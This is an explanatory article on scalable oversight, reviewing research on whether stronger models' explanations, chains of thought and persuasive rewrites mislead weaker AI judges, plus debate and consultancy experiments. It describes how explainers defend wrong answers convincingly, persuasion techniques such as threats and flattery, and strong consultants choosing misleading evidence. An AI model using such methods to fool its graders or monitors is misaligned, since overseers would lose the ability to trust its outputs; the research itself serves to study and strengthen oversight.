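# Can a stronger model's explanations persuade a weaker judge? The role of consistency and confidence

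## What does it mean for a stronger model to persuade a weaker judge?

Developers of AI systems now routinely use one language model to grade another's output. The grader may be the less capable of the two, because small models are cheap to run and no stronger model exists to grade the best one. In one example, Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, grades an answer by GPT-5.4 mini, a more capable model from OpenAI. The question asks which country in a line chart of GDP per capita ends with the second-lowest value. GPT-5.4 mini answers Ethiopia and explains that, at the right-hand edge of the chart, Pakistan's line is lowest, Ethiopia's is just above it, and the other countries all finish noticeably higher. Gemma has the chart, the question, the answer and the explanation, but no answer key, and it must choose one of four verdicts ranging from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

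Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on tasks like this one in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. The explanation is fluent and refers to specific lines in a specific place. GPT-5.4 mini can write one that reads about as well when it is defending a wrong answer, so how useful Gemma's verdict is depends on whether Gemma can tell the two apart.

If a grader accepts wrong answers because they are well explained, the benchmark score will be too high. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people, or a model that stands in for them, rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards whatever earned high ratings. Raters who fall for well-explained errors will therefore train the model to make more of them. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, note that this feedback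 has to stay accurate even once AI systems reach and exceed expert human level. Researchers call the search for ways to keep it accurate scalable oversight. Anyone who reads an AI system's reasons before deciding whether to follow its medical or legal advice is also in Gemma's position.

### Who argues and who decides

The judge is the less capable model or person that accepts or rejects an answer or chooses between two. The explainer is the more capable model that argues for an answer. An explanation, or rationale, is text that supports a particular answer, and it need not describe how the explainer reached that answer. For some items, Cai and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 mini an answer and told it to explain why this was the answer, writing as though it had reached it by itself.

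"More capable" can refer to knowledge or to skill. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the explainers read a science-fiction story that the judges could not see, so the explainers knew more without necessarily reasoning any better. Kenton and colleagues added mathematics, coding and logic tasks where both sides had the same information, so the gap came from the models' skill. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and judges as weak as Gemma 7B decided.

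In the simplest protocol, the judge sees an answer with an explanation and cannot reply. In consultancy, a model called the consultant argues for one of two answers, and the judge can question it before deciding. Experimenters usually assign the answer, and Khan's and Kenton's groups both ran each question twice, assigning the consultant the right answer once and the wrong answer once. Kenton and colleagues describe this as simulating the worst case for RLHF, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the consultant instead argues for the answer it would choose itself.

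In debate, two models argue before the same judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to judge unaided. Both debaters see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the one who said the most useful true thing, and the game is zero-sum. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening at any earlier point would have missed a fact that changes the verdict.

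The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question that has to be tested in each setting. In their one formal experiment, an image classifier judged debates about images of handwritten digits. They also had people play the game informally with photographs of cats and dogs. In their version, the agents choose their own answers and may agree. Khan's and Kenton's groups assign opposing answers in their standard debates, so one debater must always defend a false answer.

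In any protocol, the explainer has persuaded the judge when the judge switches to the explainer's answer. Khan and colleagues measure persuasiveness by win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer. They average over both assignments of sides so that neither debater benefits from having the easier answer to defend. Win rate can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, so it alone cannot show whether the judge ended up better informed.

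### When an explanation is evidence

Treat the judge as a classifier. It reads an answer, arrives at a probability that the answer is right, and accepts if the probability is high enough. A persuasive explanation raises that probability, and Bayes' rule, the rule of probability theory for revising beliefs on new evidence, gives the amount by which it ought to rise. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, sets out the odds form of the rule for a court that hears an expert witness:

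posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds restate a probability: 80% is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds are what the judge holds before the testimony, and the posterior odds are what it should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each of the two hypotheses. For an explanation it is

P(an explanation this good, if the answer is right) / P(an explanation this good, if the answer is wrong)

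Suppose an explainer can produce an explanation that the judge finds convincing for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A convincing explanation then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a judge that started at even odds should move to 3 to 2, a 60% chance that the answer is right. An unconvincing explanation has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4, so the judge should drop to 20%. If the explainer becomes more skilled and convinces the judge for 90% of wrong answers too, its explanations stop being informative, because both ratios become 1 and a rational judge should stay at 50% whatever it reads.

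The likelihood ratio also depends on the judge. A judge that can spot the bad step in an argument for a wrong answer finds that argument less convincing, so the same text may have a likelihood ratio of 1 for a weak judge and a high one for a strong judge.

Even strong evidence can leave a claim improbable. In Cuellar's example, adapted from a real case, a murdered man's jacket was missing a zipper pull tab, and police found a matching tab in the defendant's backyard. If the tab came from the jacket, a match was certain. If it did not, the chance of a match was about 1 in 101, based on a guess at how many non-matching tabs there were in the state, so the likelihood ratio is 101. But the state had some 505 million tabs, so the prior odds were 1 in 505 million and the posterior odds were 1 in 5 million. The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat 101 as the posterior odds, as if the two hypotheses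 had started out equally likely. A judge makes the same mistake when it accepts a good explanation without accounting for how hard the question was. If an explainer gets only one question in five right, the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from above raises the probability that its answer is correct from 20% to 27%.

In Cuellar's account, the court multiplies its own odds by the expert's likelihood ratio. Cuellar also reports an objection from Lund and Iyer, who hold that Bayesian reasoning does not support replacing one's own ratio with someone else's. This objection is hard to avoid when the expert is the model being assessed. The judge then has to work out its own ratio, which requires some idea of how the explanation was produced.

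Two short essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, address this question. In *The Bottom Line*, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a clever arguer. The arguer first writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a sheet, then fills the space above with every sign in favour of B and leaves out every sign in favour of A. The arguer would have written the same conclusion wherever the diamond was, so it is evidence only of who paid more. A curious inquirer lists the signs on both boxes first, then writes down 85% for box B, and would have written a different number if the signs had been different. Like the arguer, an explainer that receives its answer from the experimenter starts with a fixed conclusion.

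The follow-up deals with an arguer who may say only true things but can choose which. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a coin that lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that flips 4, 6 and 9 came up heads. How probable is the heads-biased coin? It depends on the speaker's rule for choosing what to report, and the arithmetic is easy to do for a few rules:

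- The speaker settled on those three flips before tossing. Each head doubles the odds, which makes 8 to 1, or 89%.
- The speaker reports every head and no tails. The other seven flips were tails, and the odds fall to 1 to 16, or 6%.
- The speaker names three heads whenever there are three to name. That is possible in 99.7% of runs with the heads-biased coin and in 70% of runs with the other, a likelihood ratio of 1.4, which makes 59%.

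A one-sided explainer with plenty of material behaves much like the speaker in the last case. Even if all its statements are true, the judge should hardly change its judgment.

The protocols give the judge different evidence. In assigned consultancy, the consultant argues for each answer in turn, so the fact that it argues for an answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, and only the quality of the argument can be informative. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it picks the right one of two answers 80% of the time, its choice alone has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a judge that knows this record should move from even odds to 80% before reading the argument. When an explanation accompanies an answer the judge would have seen anyway, the explainer's record is already part of the prior odds, and the explanation should move the judge further only to the extent that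 right answers get better explanations than wrong ones.

A judge still has reason to consider arguments. Yudkowsky himself warns against ignoring them, since a blue stamp on box B is evidence even if a paid arguer points it out. If a judge can check a cited line of a proof or a spot on a chart, it can use what it finds as evidence. For claims the judge can't check, one commenter on the essay suggests asking how good a case this arguer would have made if the evidence were evenly balanced. The judge then becomes more confident in the arguer's conclusion if the actual case is better than that, and less confident if it is worse. To do this, the judge must know how good the arguer is, and a weak judge facing a much stronger model may have little idea. Yudkowsky thinks that two opposed arguers come almost as close to the truth as one curious inquirer, at least when there are just two boxes, because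 each has a motive to bring up what the other leaves out.

### Counting what an explanation does

An explanation persuades a judge when the judge gives a different verdict on the same answer with the explanation than without it. The explanation corrects the judge if it changes a wrong verdict to a right one, and misleads the judge if it does the reverse. A judge that keeps its verdict is rightly unmoved if the verdict was right and wrongly unmoved if it was wrong, as when it still rejects a right answer after seeing a sound explanation. By this definition, persuasion is neither good nor bad in itself, since a judge that nobody could persuade would never be corrected.

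For a whole set of answers Cai and colleagues use two rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and should be high. The incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects, and should be low. Here is an invented judge that marks 100 right and 100 wrong answers, first bare and then with explanations:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
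|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 89 |
| Right answers rejected | 20 | 11 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 | 55 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 60 | 45 |
| CRR | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| IRR | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 67% |

If the judge only changed verdicts from reject to accept, the explanations corrected it on 9 answers and misled it on 15. It kept a correct verdict on 125 and an incorrect one on 51. Accuracy falls by only three points because the 9 corrections offset most of the 15 new errors, but the judge now accepts 55 wrong answers, up from 40. A developer who used the share of accepted answers as a score would report 60% in the first run and 72% in the second, although the model is right half the time.

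Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that accuracy mixes up. Imagine that each answer leaves the judge with some amount of support for it. Wrong answers scatter in a bell curve around a low average, right answers in an equally wide curve around a higher one, and the judge accepts everything above a certain bar. Discriminability, written d', is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the position of the bar, measured from the midpoint between the averages, so that a lower c means readier acceptance. Both follow from the two rates:

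d' = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½ [z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

Here z is the standard normal quantile function, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. Without explanations, the judge in the table has a d' of 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09 and a c of −0.29. With them, z(0.45) is −0.13 and z(0.11) is −1.23, so d' is 1.10 and c is −0.68. The judge tells right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, but its lower c means it accepts both more readily. Cai and colleagues call this readier acceptance plausibility capture.

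In the bell-curve model, shifting the bar from −0.29 to −0.68 is equivalent to multiplying the judge's odds that an answer is right by about 1.5 every time it sees an explanation. The judge therefore treats the presence of an explanation as mild evidence for the answer. But every answer in the set, right or wrong, came with an explanation, so the presence of one had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was not evidence either way.

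A lower bar for accepting answers can also improve accuracy. If 80% of the answers had been right, accuracy would have risen from 76% to 80% with the same two pairs of rates, because right answers would have far outnumbered wrong ones. The best bar depends on the mix of right and wrong answers and on how serious each kind of error is, and an explanation that all answers share gives the judge no information about either.

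Accuracy can hide even worse failures. Cai and colleagues point out that a judge that accepts everything scores 50% on a balanced set, the same as one that tosses a coin. They also decline to use the flip rate, the share of correct rejections that an explanation turns into acceptances. A judge that rejects 80 wrong answers and then accepts 40 of them after seeing explanations has the same flip rate as one that rejects 4 and then accepts 2, but the first makes twenty times as many additional errors.

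### Calibration and overconfidence

Besides accepting or rejecting an answer, a judge can assign it a probability of being correct, and that probability can be poorly calibrated. Calibration is how closely the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. If a judge gives 80% to each of 50 answers and 40 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident by 20 points. Good calibration does not require good discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers in a set are right, a judge that gives every answer 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless as a grader.

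An explanation that leaves the judge unsure does little harm, which is a reason to ask judges for probabilities. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes debates in which judges could report low confidence whenever the exchange had taught them nothing useful. It argues that debate can still serve for oversight when it leaves some questions undecided, provided that judges avoid being "exploitably confidently wrong". A training process can give little weight to a verdict held at 55%, but it will reward the model for whatever produced a wrong verdict held at 95%, because nothing marks that verdict as unreliable.

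Explainers can also be overconfident. Their stated confidence is the certainty they express in words or as a number, which may differ from the model's internal probabilities. Like the rest of the explanation, a statement such as "I am certain" should sway a judge only if the explainer writes it more often for right answers than for wrong ones.

Overconfidence also makes a judge less likely to change its verdict when it sees new evidence. Suppose two judges have read the same explanation for a wrong answer, and the evidence so far warrants 70% confidence in that answer. One judge is 70% confident and the other is 95% confident. Both then learn of a flaw that is five times as likely to turn up if the answer is wrong as if it is right. The calibrated judge drops to 32% and rejects the answer, while the overconfident one drops to 79% and still accepts it.

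## Does adding an explanation change the judge's verdict?

JUPE (Judge Under Plausible Explanation), a benchmark built by Cai and colleagues, holds each answer fixed and varies only the explanation. It contains 250 questions about images, and its 14 judges are multimodal models, which take images as well as text.

The questions concern medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. GPT-5.4, the larger sibling of GPT-5.4 mini, first screened the questions, and Cai and colleagues dropped any that it got wrong or flagged as ambiguous or mislabelled. GPT-5.4 mini then answered 180 of the rest, 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. The judges saw these answers under six conditions:

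- None: the answer stands alone.
- Plain: GPT-5.4 mini looks at the image, the question and the answer, and explains in 80 to 100 words why this is the answer.
- Chain of thought: the judge sees the reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini wrote together with its answer.
- Persuasive: GPT-5.4 mini rewrites that reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques, such as expert endorsement, compliments or threats.
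- Vacuous: one stock paragraph accompanies every answer. It claims that "several key visual elements stand out" but never names one.
- Mismatched: the reasoning belongs to another question from the same domain, so an answer about GDP may come with a text about Tajikistan's disease burden.

GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, answered only 47% of these questions correctly. Some judges did better when they answered the questions themselves, such as Gemini 3 Flash at 74%, and some did worse, such as Gemma 3-4B at 38%. JUPE therefore isolates the effect of an explanation and does not measure the effect of a capability gap between explainer and judge.

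### Judges accept more right answers and more wrong ones

These are the averages over the 14 judges, with the changes in c and d' relative to no explanation:

| Explanation | CRR (wrong answers rejected) | IRR (right answers rejected) | Change in c | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | | |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
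| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Vacuous | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Without explanations, the judges already accepted most wrong answers. Plain explanations lowered the CRR by 12.7 percentage points and the IRR by 10.7, chains of thought by 13.8 and 11.6, and persuasive texts by 12.5 and 10.7. Because the two changes nearly cancel, accuracy fell only from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. But plain explanations raised the share of GPT-5.4 mini's answers that the average judge accepted from about 67% to 78%.

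The criterion c, the bar for acceptance, dropped for 12 of the 14 judges, and the average drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The three average changes in discriminability (d') are close to zero, but their 95% confidence intervals together run from −0.16 to +0.31, so a small loss or a moderate gain is possible. The evidence for plausibility capture is that the bar dropped without a clear change in discriminability.

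When a judge had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, adding a plausible one led it to accept the answer 36–39% of the time and to call it "definitely correct" 23% of the time. Some of these reversals are noise, since the prompt also grew longer and the order of the four verdicts changed at random. The vacuous paragraph, which involved the same changes but gave no reasons, produced rates of 10% and 7%. Roughly a quarter of these firm rejections were therefore reversed because of the content of the explanations.

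The judges varied widely around this average. The eight open-source models lost about 20 points of CRR, and InternVL3.5-8B, one of the smaller ones, fell from 41.7% to 10.4% with plain explanations. Four of the six proprietary models lost between 4 and 13 points, and the other two gained. With 96 wrong answers, each answer counts for about one point, so a difference of a few points for a single judge means little.

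The effect also appeared outside the original set-up. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the plain explanations for the same answers, the CRR fell by 12.4 points, and largely the same judges had the biggest drops. Plain explanations by xAI's Grok 4.6 lowered the average CRR of 12 judges from 73.0% to 57.5% on a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes. Six open-source judges also rated responses in which the explanation and the answer were a single text, as they usually are in a chatbot's reply. In this format, explanations raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.20–0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were in separate fields.

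### Judges respond to support for the answer

The vacuous control paragraph made the judges slightly stricter, so the mere presence of an explanation does not make them more lenient. The mismatched control text made all 14 judges stricter, and on average they rejected more than half of the right answers. The judges' verdicts therefore depend on whether the explanation fits the question and supports the answer.

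A wrong answer can easily pass that test, because an explainer can produce a text that fits the question and backs the answer whether or not the image supports it. To catch the error, a judge would have to compare each claim with the image, and the results suggest that most judges do too little of this. On the set of everyday scenes, Cai and colleagues added a red box around whatever object the answer named. The box marked an object that was really in the image, even when it was the wrong answer to the question. With the box added, the CRR fell by another 7.2 points, to 50.3%.

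Rhetoric made no measurable difference to how much an explanation lowered the CRR. Three language models rated, from 1 to 5, how far each text pushed the reader by means other than describing evidence. Plain explanations averaged 1.5, and the 41 persuasion techniques averaged between 1.8 and 3.0. Across the techniques, the correlation between this rating and the fall in CRR was zero. Threats, rated the most rhetorical technique, lowered the CRR by 15.2 points, and "information-dense" writing, rated the least rhetorical, lowered it by 14.4.

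GPT-5.4 mini was instructed to preserve the evidence in the original reasoning, so every persuasive text already contained a plausible case, and no technique scored much above the middle of the scale. The experiment indicates that rhetoric adds little to a plausible case, but it didn't test how well threats or flattery work alone.

### The judges that resisted

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers without an explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% with one. Its threshold for accepting an answer rose by 0.11 or 0.12 with each kind of plausible explanation, and by 0.11 with the vacuous paragraph. Evidently, explanations supporting an answer did not make this judge more likely to accept it.

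GPT-5.6 Luna started much lower, at 28.1%, and rose to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Its d' improved by 0.22 to 0.50, but it also improved by 0.29 with the vacuous paragraph, which contained nothing to learn from, so the gains aren't clear evidence that the judge learned from what it read. On the everyday scenes, plain explanations lowered its CRR by 4.2 points, so its resistance may be partly due to the particular questions in the first set.

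Being able to answer the questions does not seem to protect a judge from persuasion. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 47% of them correctly, against 74% for Gemini 3 Flash, whose CRR fell by 8 to 10 points. The 70 easy questions in JUPE test this more directly. The judges answered 93.2% of them correctly on average, so GPT-5.4 mini had to write deliberately wrong answers. The judges rejected 84% of these answers when they saw no explanation and 77% when they saw a persuasive one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every easy question correctly, yet it accepted 14% of the wrong answers without an explanation and about 20% with one. Because this set has no right answers to judge, we can't tell whether the explanations made Flash-Lite more willing to accept any answer or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

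The judges gave all of these verdicts quickly. Cai and colleagues set the proprietary judges' reasoning to the lowest level available and asked for a single letter. In a side test, six open-source judges wrote out their reasoning before rating the answers, and explanations still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 0.08–0.14.

### Long reasoning chains move weak and strong judges in opposite directions

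Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, including doubts and changes of mind. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) showed such chains to ten judges, three of which they count as strong (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). Each judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without giving any reasoning of its own.

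One question was who the girl is in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, first placed the song on the wrong album, then mentioned a fan who took part in the shoot, and finally answered Amanda Kessel. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. Nothing after the first mistake sounded out of place, and the weak judges accepted the answer.

On 500 factual questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B was right only 23.2% of the time. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers. Converted to the rates used above, five of their judges did as follows, each pair of figures showing the result without and then with the chain:

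| Judge | CRR | IRR | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 14% | 16% → 4% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| Llama3-70B | 42% → 26% | 6% → 6% | 1.3 → 0.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70% → 71% | 11% → 17% | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% → 77% | 9% → 25% | 1.5 → 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% → 92% | 9% → 44% | 1.9 → 1.6 |

The two weak judges, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-70B, became more lenient, much like the judges in JUPE. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became stricter and more accurate, with Claude's accuracy rising from 75.8% to 84.0%. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can find errors in the reasoning chain and use them to reach a verdict.

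The converted figures show that Claude also began to reject 44% of the right answers, and that its d' did not improve. More than three-quarters of the answers are wrong, so a judge can gain accuracy simply by rejecting more answers. A stricter standard for accepting answers therefore explains the improvement at least as well as better error detection does. The d' values are rough because the set has only 116 right answers, but none of the five indicates better discrimination.

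Easy questions can make weak judges look accurate for the same reason. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Qwen3-8B answered 94% correctly. Reading the chains raised its accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, because it accepted 99% of the answers. On a set of competition problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, reading the chains lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

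The strong judges were less strict when the explainer changed. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and chains for Natural Questions, all six judges tested became much more willing to accept the answers. GPT-4o went from accepting 17% of the wrong answers to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 12% to 63%. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's chains look well structured and plausible even when they lead to a wrong answer.

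They also inserted four true but irrelevant statements into some of Qwen3-8B's chains, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements came at the start, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Making the statements false usually lowered acceptance further, though adding more false statements did not always lower it more. The answers had not changed, so the judges were marking down untidy reasoning.

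### Arguments for and against, with people as judges

People can be influenced in the same way, even on questions of common sense. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used 100 multiple-choice questions about social situations and everyday knowledge. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument that the official answer was plausible and one that it was implausible, then did the same for a wrong option. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the official answer is the bedroom. The argument for this answer is that a bedroom is a quiet, private space, and the argument against it is that many people share theirs.

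Human raters scored each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading the argument for it, the argument against it, or both, and 17 language models did the same. The human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study by the same group. These are the average changes on the 50 questions about social situations:

| Judge and answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
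| People, right answer | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| People, wrong answer | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| OpenAI models, right answer | +0.26 | −1.70 | −0.60 |
| OpenAI models, wrong answer | +0.88 | −0.74 | +0.16 |
| Other models, right answer | +0.42 | −1.09 | −0.32 |
| Other models, wrong answer | +0.82 | −0.45 | +0.22 |

Arguments against an answer changed people's and models' ratings more than arguments for it did. Ratings of right answers fell even when the judges read both arguments. Results were similar on the 50 questions about everyday knowledge, except that people's ratings of wrong answers fell slightly when they read both arguments.

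Oddly, people thought less of a right answer after reading an argument for it. Palta and colleagues offer an explanation from the philosophy of language. Listeners expect a speaker to say no more than is needed, so someone who argues at length that an obvious answer is "plausible" seems to imply that it's no better than plausible. On average, the models didn't react this way. Perhaps people take an argument as a hint about what its author thinks, while models mostly take it as support for the answer.

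The supporting arguments also made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. On the social questions, people's average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by 1.76 points without arguments and by 1.03 points with supporting arguments. The models' ratings also moved closer together, though wrong answers start lower on the scale and have more room to rise.

In all of these experiments, the judge assesses someone else's answer, but in conversation a model often has to assess an objection to its own. Kim and Khashabi (2025) studied this case in *Challenging the Evaluator*, using rebuttals that contain a rival model's full chain of thought, part of it, or only its answer. Comparing the first and third separates the effect of the reasoning from the effect of being contradicted. They also used casual challenges, some as brief as "Are you sure?". The shift found in JUPE does not depend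 on this kind of social pressure, because no user pushes back.

### Is it rational to move towards a good explanation?

One could argue that the judges are behaving as a sensible reader would. Someone who can't see why an answer is correct may wrongly reject it, and an explanation that points to the relevant line on the chart prevents this mistake. With explanations, the judges in JUPE did reject fewer correct answers. In ordinary use, answers with careful reasons may well be correct more often than answers without any, so it isn't foolish for a judge to have learned to trust them.

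If explanations worked this way in JUPE, they should have helped right answers more than wrong ones and so raised d'. On average, d' barely rose. It rose more for some judges, such as Gemma 3-27B, whose d' went up by 0.66 with chains of thought and whose accuracy improved. But d' fell for about as many judges as it rose for, and with 180 answers per judge, each judge's figures are noisy.

In another test, Cai and colleagues gave 11 of the judges a blank picture, so that the text was the only new information about what the image showed. Plain explanations cut the rejection rate from 59.9% to 37.1% for wrong answers and from 54.3% to 29.6% for right ones. The judges accepted many more answers, but their verdicts were no more informative, because an acceptance was 1.1 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one with or without the explanation.

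A general belief that explained answers tend to be right does not justify the shift either. Under that belief, the vacuous paragraph should have made the judge at least slightly more favorable to the answer, but it did not. Trusting only explanations with specific reasons would not have helped, because GPT-5.4 mini gave specific reasons for both right and wrong answers.

The lower bar also didn't suit the mix of answers. Slightly more answers were wrong than right, so the best bar under the bell-curve model is about +0.2. Based on the average rates in JUPE, the judges' bar was about −0.5 without explanations and −0.8 with plain ones, so they were already too lenient and became more lenient with plain explanations.

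The weak judges in the study by Tu and colleagues did worse, because their d' fell. Uninformative explanations can lower d' if some happen to convince the judge more than others for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. The judge's sense of support then varies more for right and wrong answers alike, so the two bell curves overlap more. A rational judge would give such explanations no weight, but Qwen3-8B evidently gave them a good deal and relied less on what it already knew.

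### Telling the judge to be careful

If explanations lower a judge's bar for accepting an answer, an instruction might raise it again. Cai and colleagues tested five one-sentence instructions on ten judges reading persuasive explanations. These judges rejected 40.2% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 24.4% with a persuasive one. Telling them to be conservative about accepting answers raised the rejection rate to 30.4%, and telling them to determine their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias them, or that it might be persuasive, raised the rate by about one percentage point in each case. Asking them to summarise the explanation first made no difference on average.

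Instructing the judge to be conservative recovered more than a third of the loss, but it also raised the rejection of right answers from 11.3% to 14.3%. The d' calculated from these averages hardly changes, so the instruction makes the judge slightly stricter without helping it see which explanations are sound. It can still be useful when the main problem is that the judge has become too lenient.

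How much each instruction helps depends heavily on the model. With the conservative instruction, Gemma 3-12B's CRR rose from 25.8% to 48.5%, higher than its score without explanations, while InternVL3.5-8B's fell by one point. Summarising nearly doubled Qwen3-VL-8B's CRR but lowered Gemma 3-27B's by almost nine points. A developer would have to test each instruction on their own judge, using answers whose correctness is known.

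The instruction to answer first was probably not tested fairly. The judges were still told to output only a letter, so they could not work out their own answer in writing before comparing it with the explainer's.

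## Does a stronger or better-trained explainer leave the judge better informed?

GPT-5.4 mini, the explainer in JUPE, was worse at the questions than some of its judges, and nobody had trained it to persuade them. A more capable explainer might help a judge more, because it can find and point out the detail that settles a question. But it might also become so good at defending any answer that its explanations carry no information. Researchers have strengthened explainers by letting them see what the judge can't, by keeping only their most persuasive arguments, or by training them on the judge's verdicts.

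### A judge that sees six pixels

The simplest weak judge in this literature is an image classifier that must identify a handwritten digit from a few of its pixels. Irving and colleagues trained it on MNIST, a standard collection of such digits, and showed it either six or four pixels drawn at random from the non-blank part of each image.

Two debaters see the whole image. One claims the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing a pixel until they reach the limit. They choose which pixels the judge sees but can't misreport them. The debater whose digit the judge scores higher wins.

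The debaters choose their moves by search, without any learning. Before each move, a search program tries 10,000 continuations and checks how the judge would decide each one, so both sides have very precise information about what will sway it. The dishonest debater also gets to try all nine false digits on every image, and the honest debater is counted as losing if any of them succeeds. The true digit therefore has to beat every rival, which makes the test about as hard as picking the right digit out of ten.

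| Share of images on which the right digit wins | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar need not commit to a digit | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, both digits fixed in advance | 85.2% | 88.9% |

Debate helps the judge a great deal, but much of the benefit depends on making the liar commit to one wrong digit. In the middle row, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, and it can change its target as pixels appear. With four pixels, this freedom removes more than two-thirds of the gain from debate.

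With six pixels, the lies that still fooled the judge were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a 5 is easily mistaken for an 8. The honest debater could refute the lie by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules allow only non-blank pixels, so it loses despite having the right answer.

The experiment compares debate only with random pixels, so it doesn't show how well the judge would do with a single explainer or with explainers of different strengths.

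### Turning up the pressure

A 2026 repetition of the experiment tested both. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four of them. The six sets of images are two versions each of MNIST, pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs. On plain MNIST, the judge correctly identifies 60.6% of digits from four random cells. If an honest helper picked the best four cells, the figure would be 99.2%.

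The consultant in this version chooses whichever class can get it the highest score from the judge, and it reveals all four cells. In debate, the first player also names a class, but a second player chooses half of the cells and tries to lower that score.

The experiment varies strength by limiting how selective the players are. For each class, the consultant can rank all 58,905 possible sets of four cells by how strongly they make the judge favour that class. The strongest consultant shows the top-ranked set. Weaker consultants show a set drawn at random from a larger group near the top, and the weakest draws from all the sets. The weakest consultant still names the class with the highest average score, which is the class the judge would choose if it averaged its scores over every possible set.

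As the consultant grew stronger, consultancy's accuracy fell on all six sets of images, by 3.1 percentage points on plain MNIST and by up to 22.8 on the altered version. The harder the consultant searched, the more often it found an unusual set of cells that made a wrong class look better than the right one. Debate lost little accuracy, and at full strength it was 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more accurate than consultancy.

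Debate never beat the weakest consultant by more than 2.9 points. The second player seems to have done little more than keep the first away from the most misleading cells. A developer could have got almost the same accuracy by averaging the judge's own guesses.

On five of the six sets, however, the judge's own reading of the cells became more accurate as the consultant got stronger, because the consultant chose clearer evidence. It got worse only when the consultant was 78–95% of the way to full strength. Someone who tested only moderately strong consultants would have concluded that a stronger consultant helps the judge.

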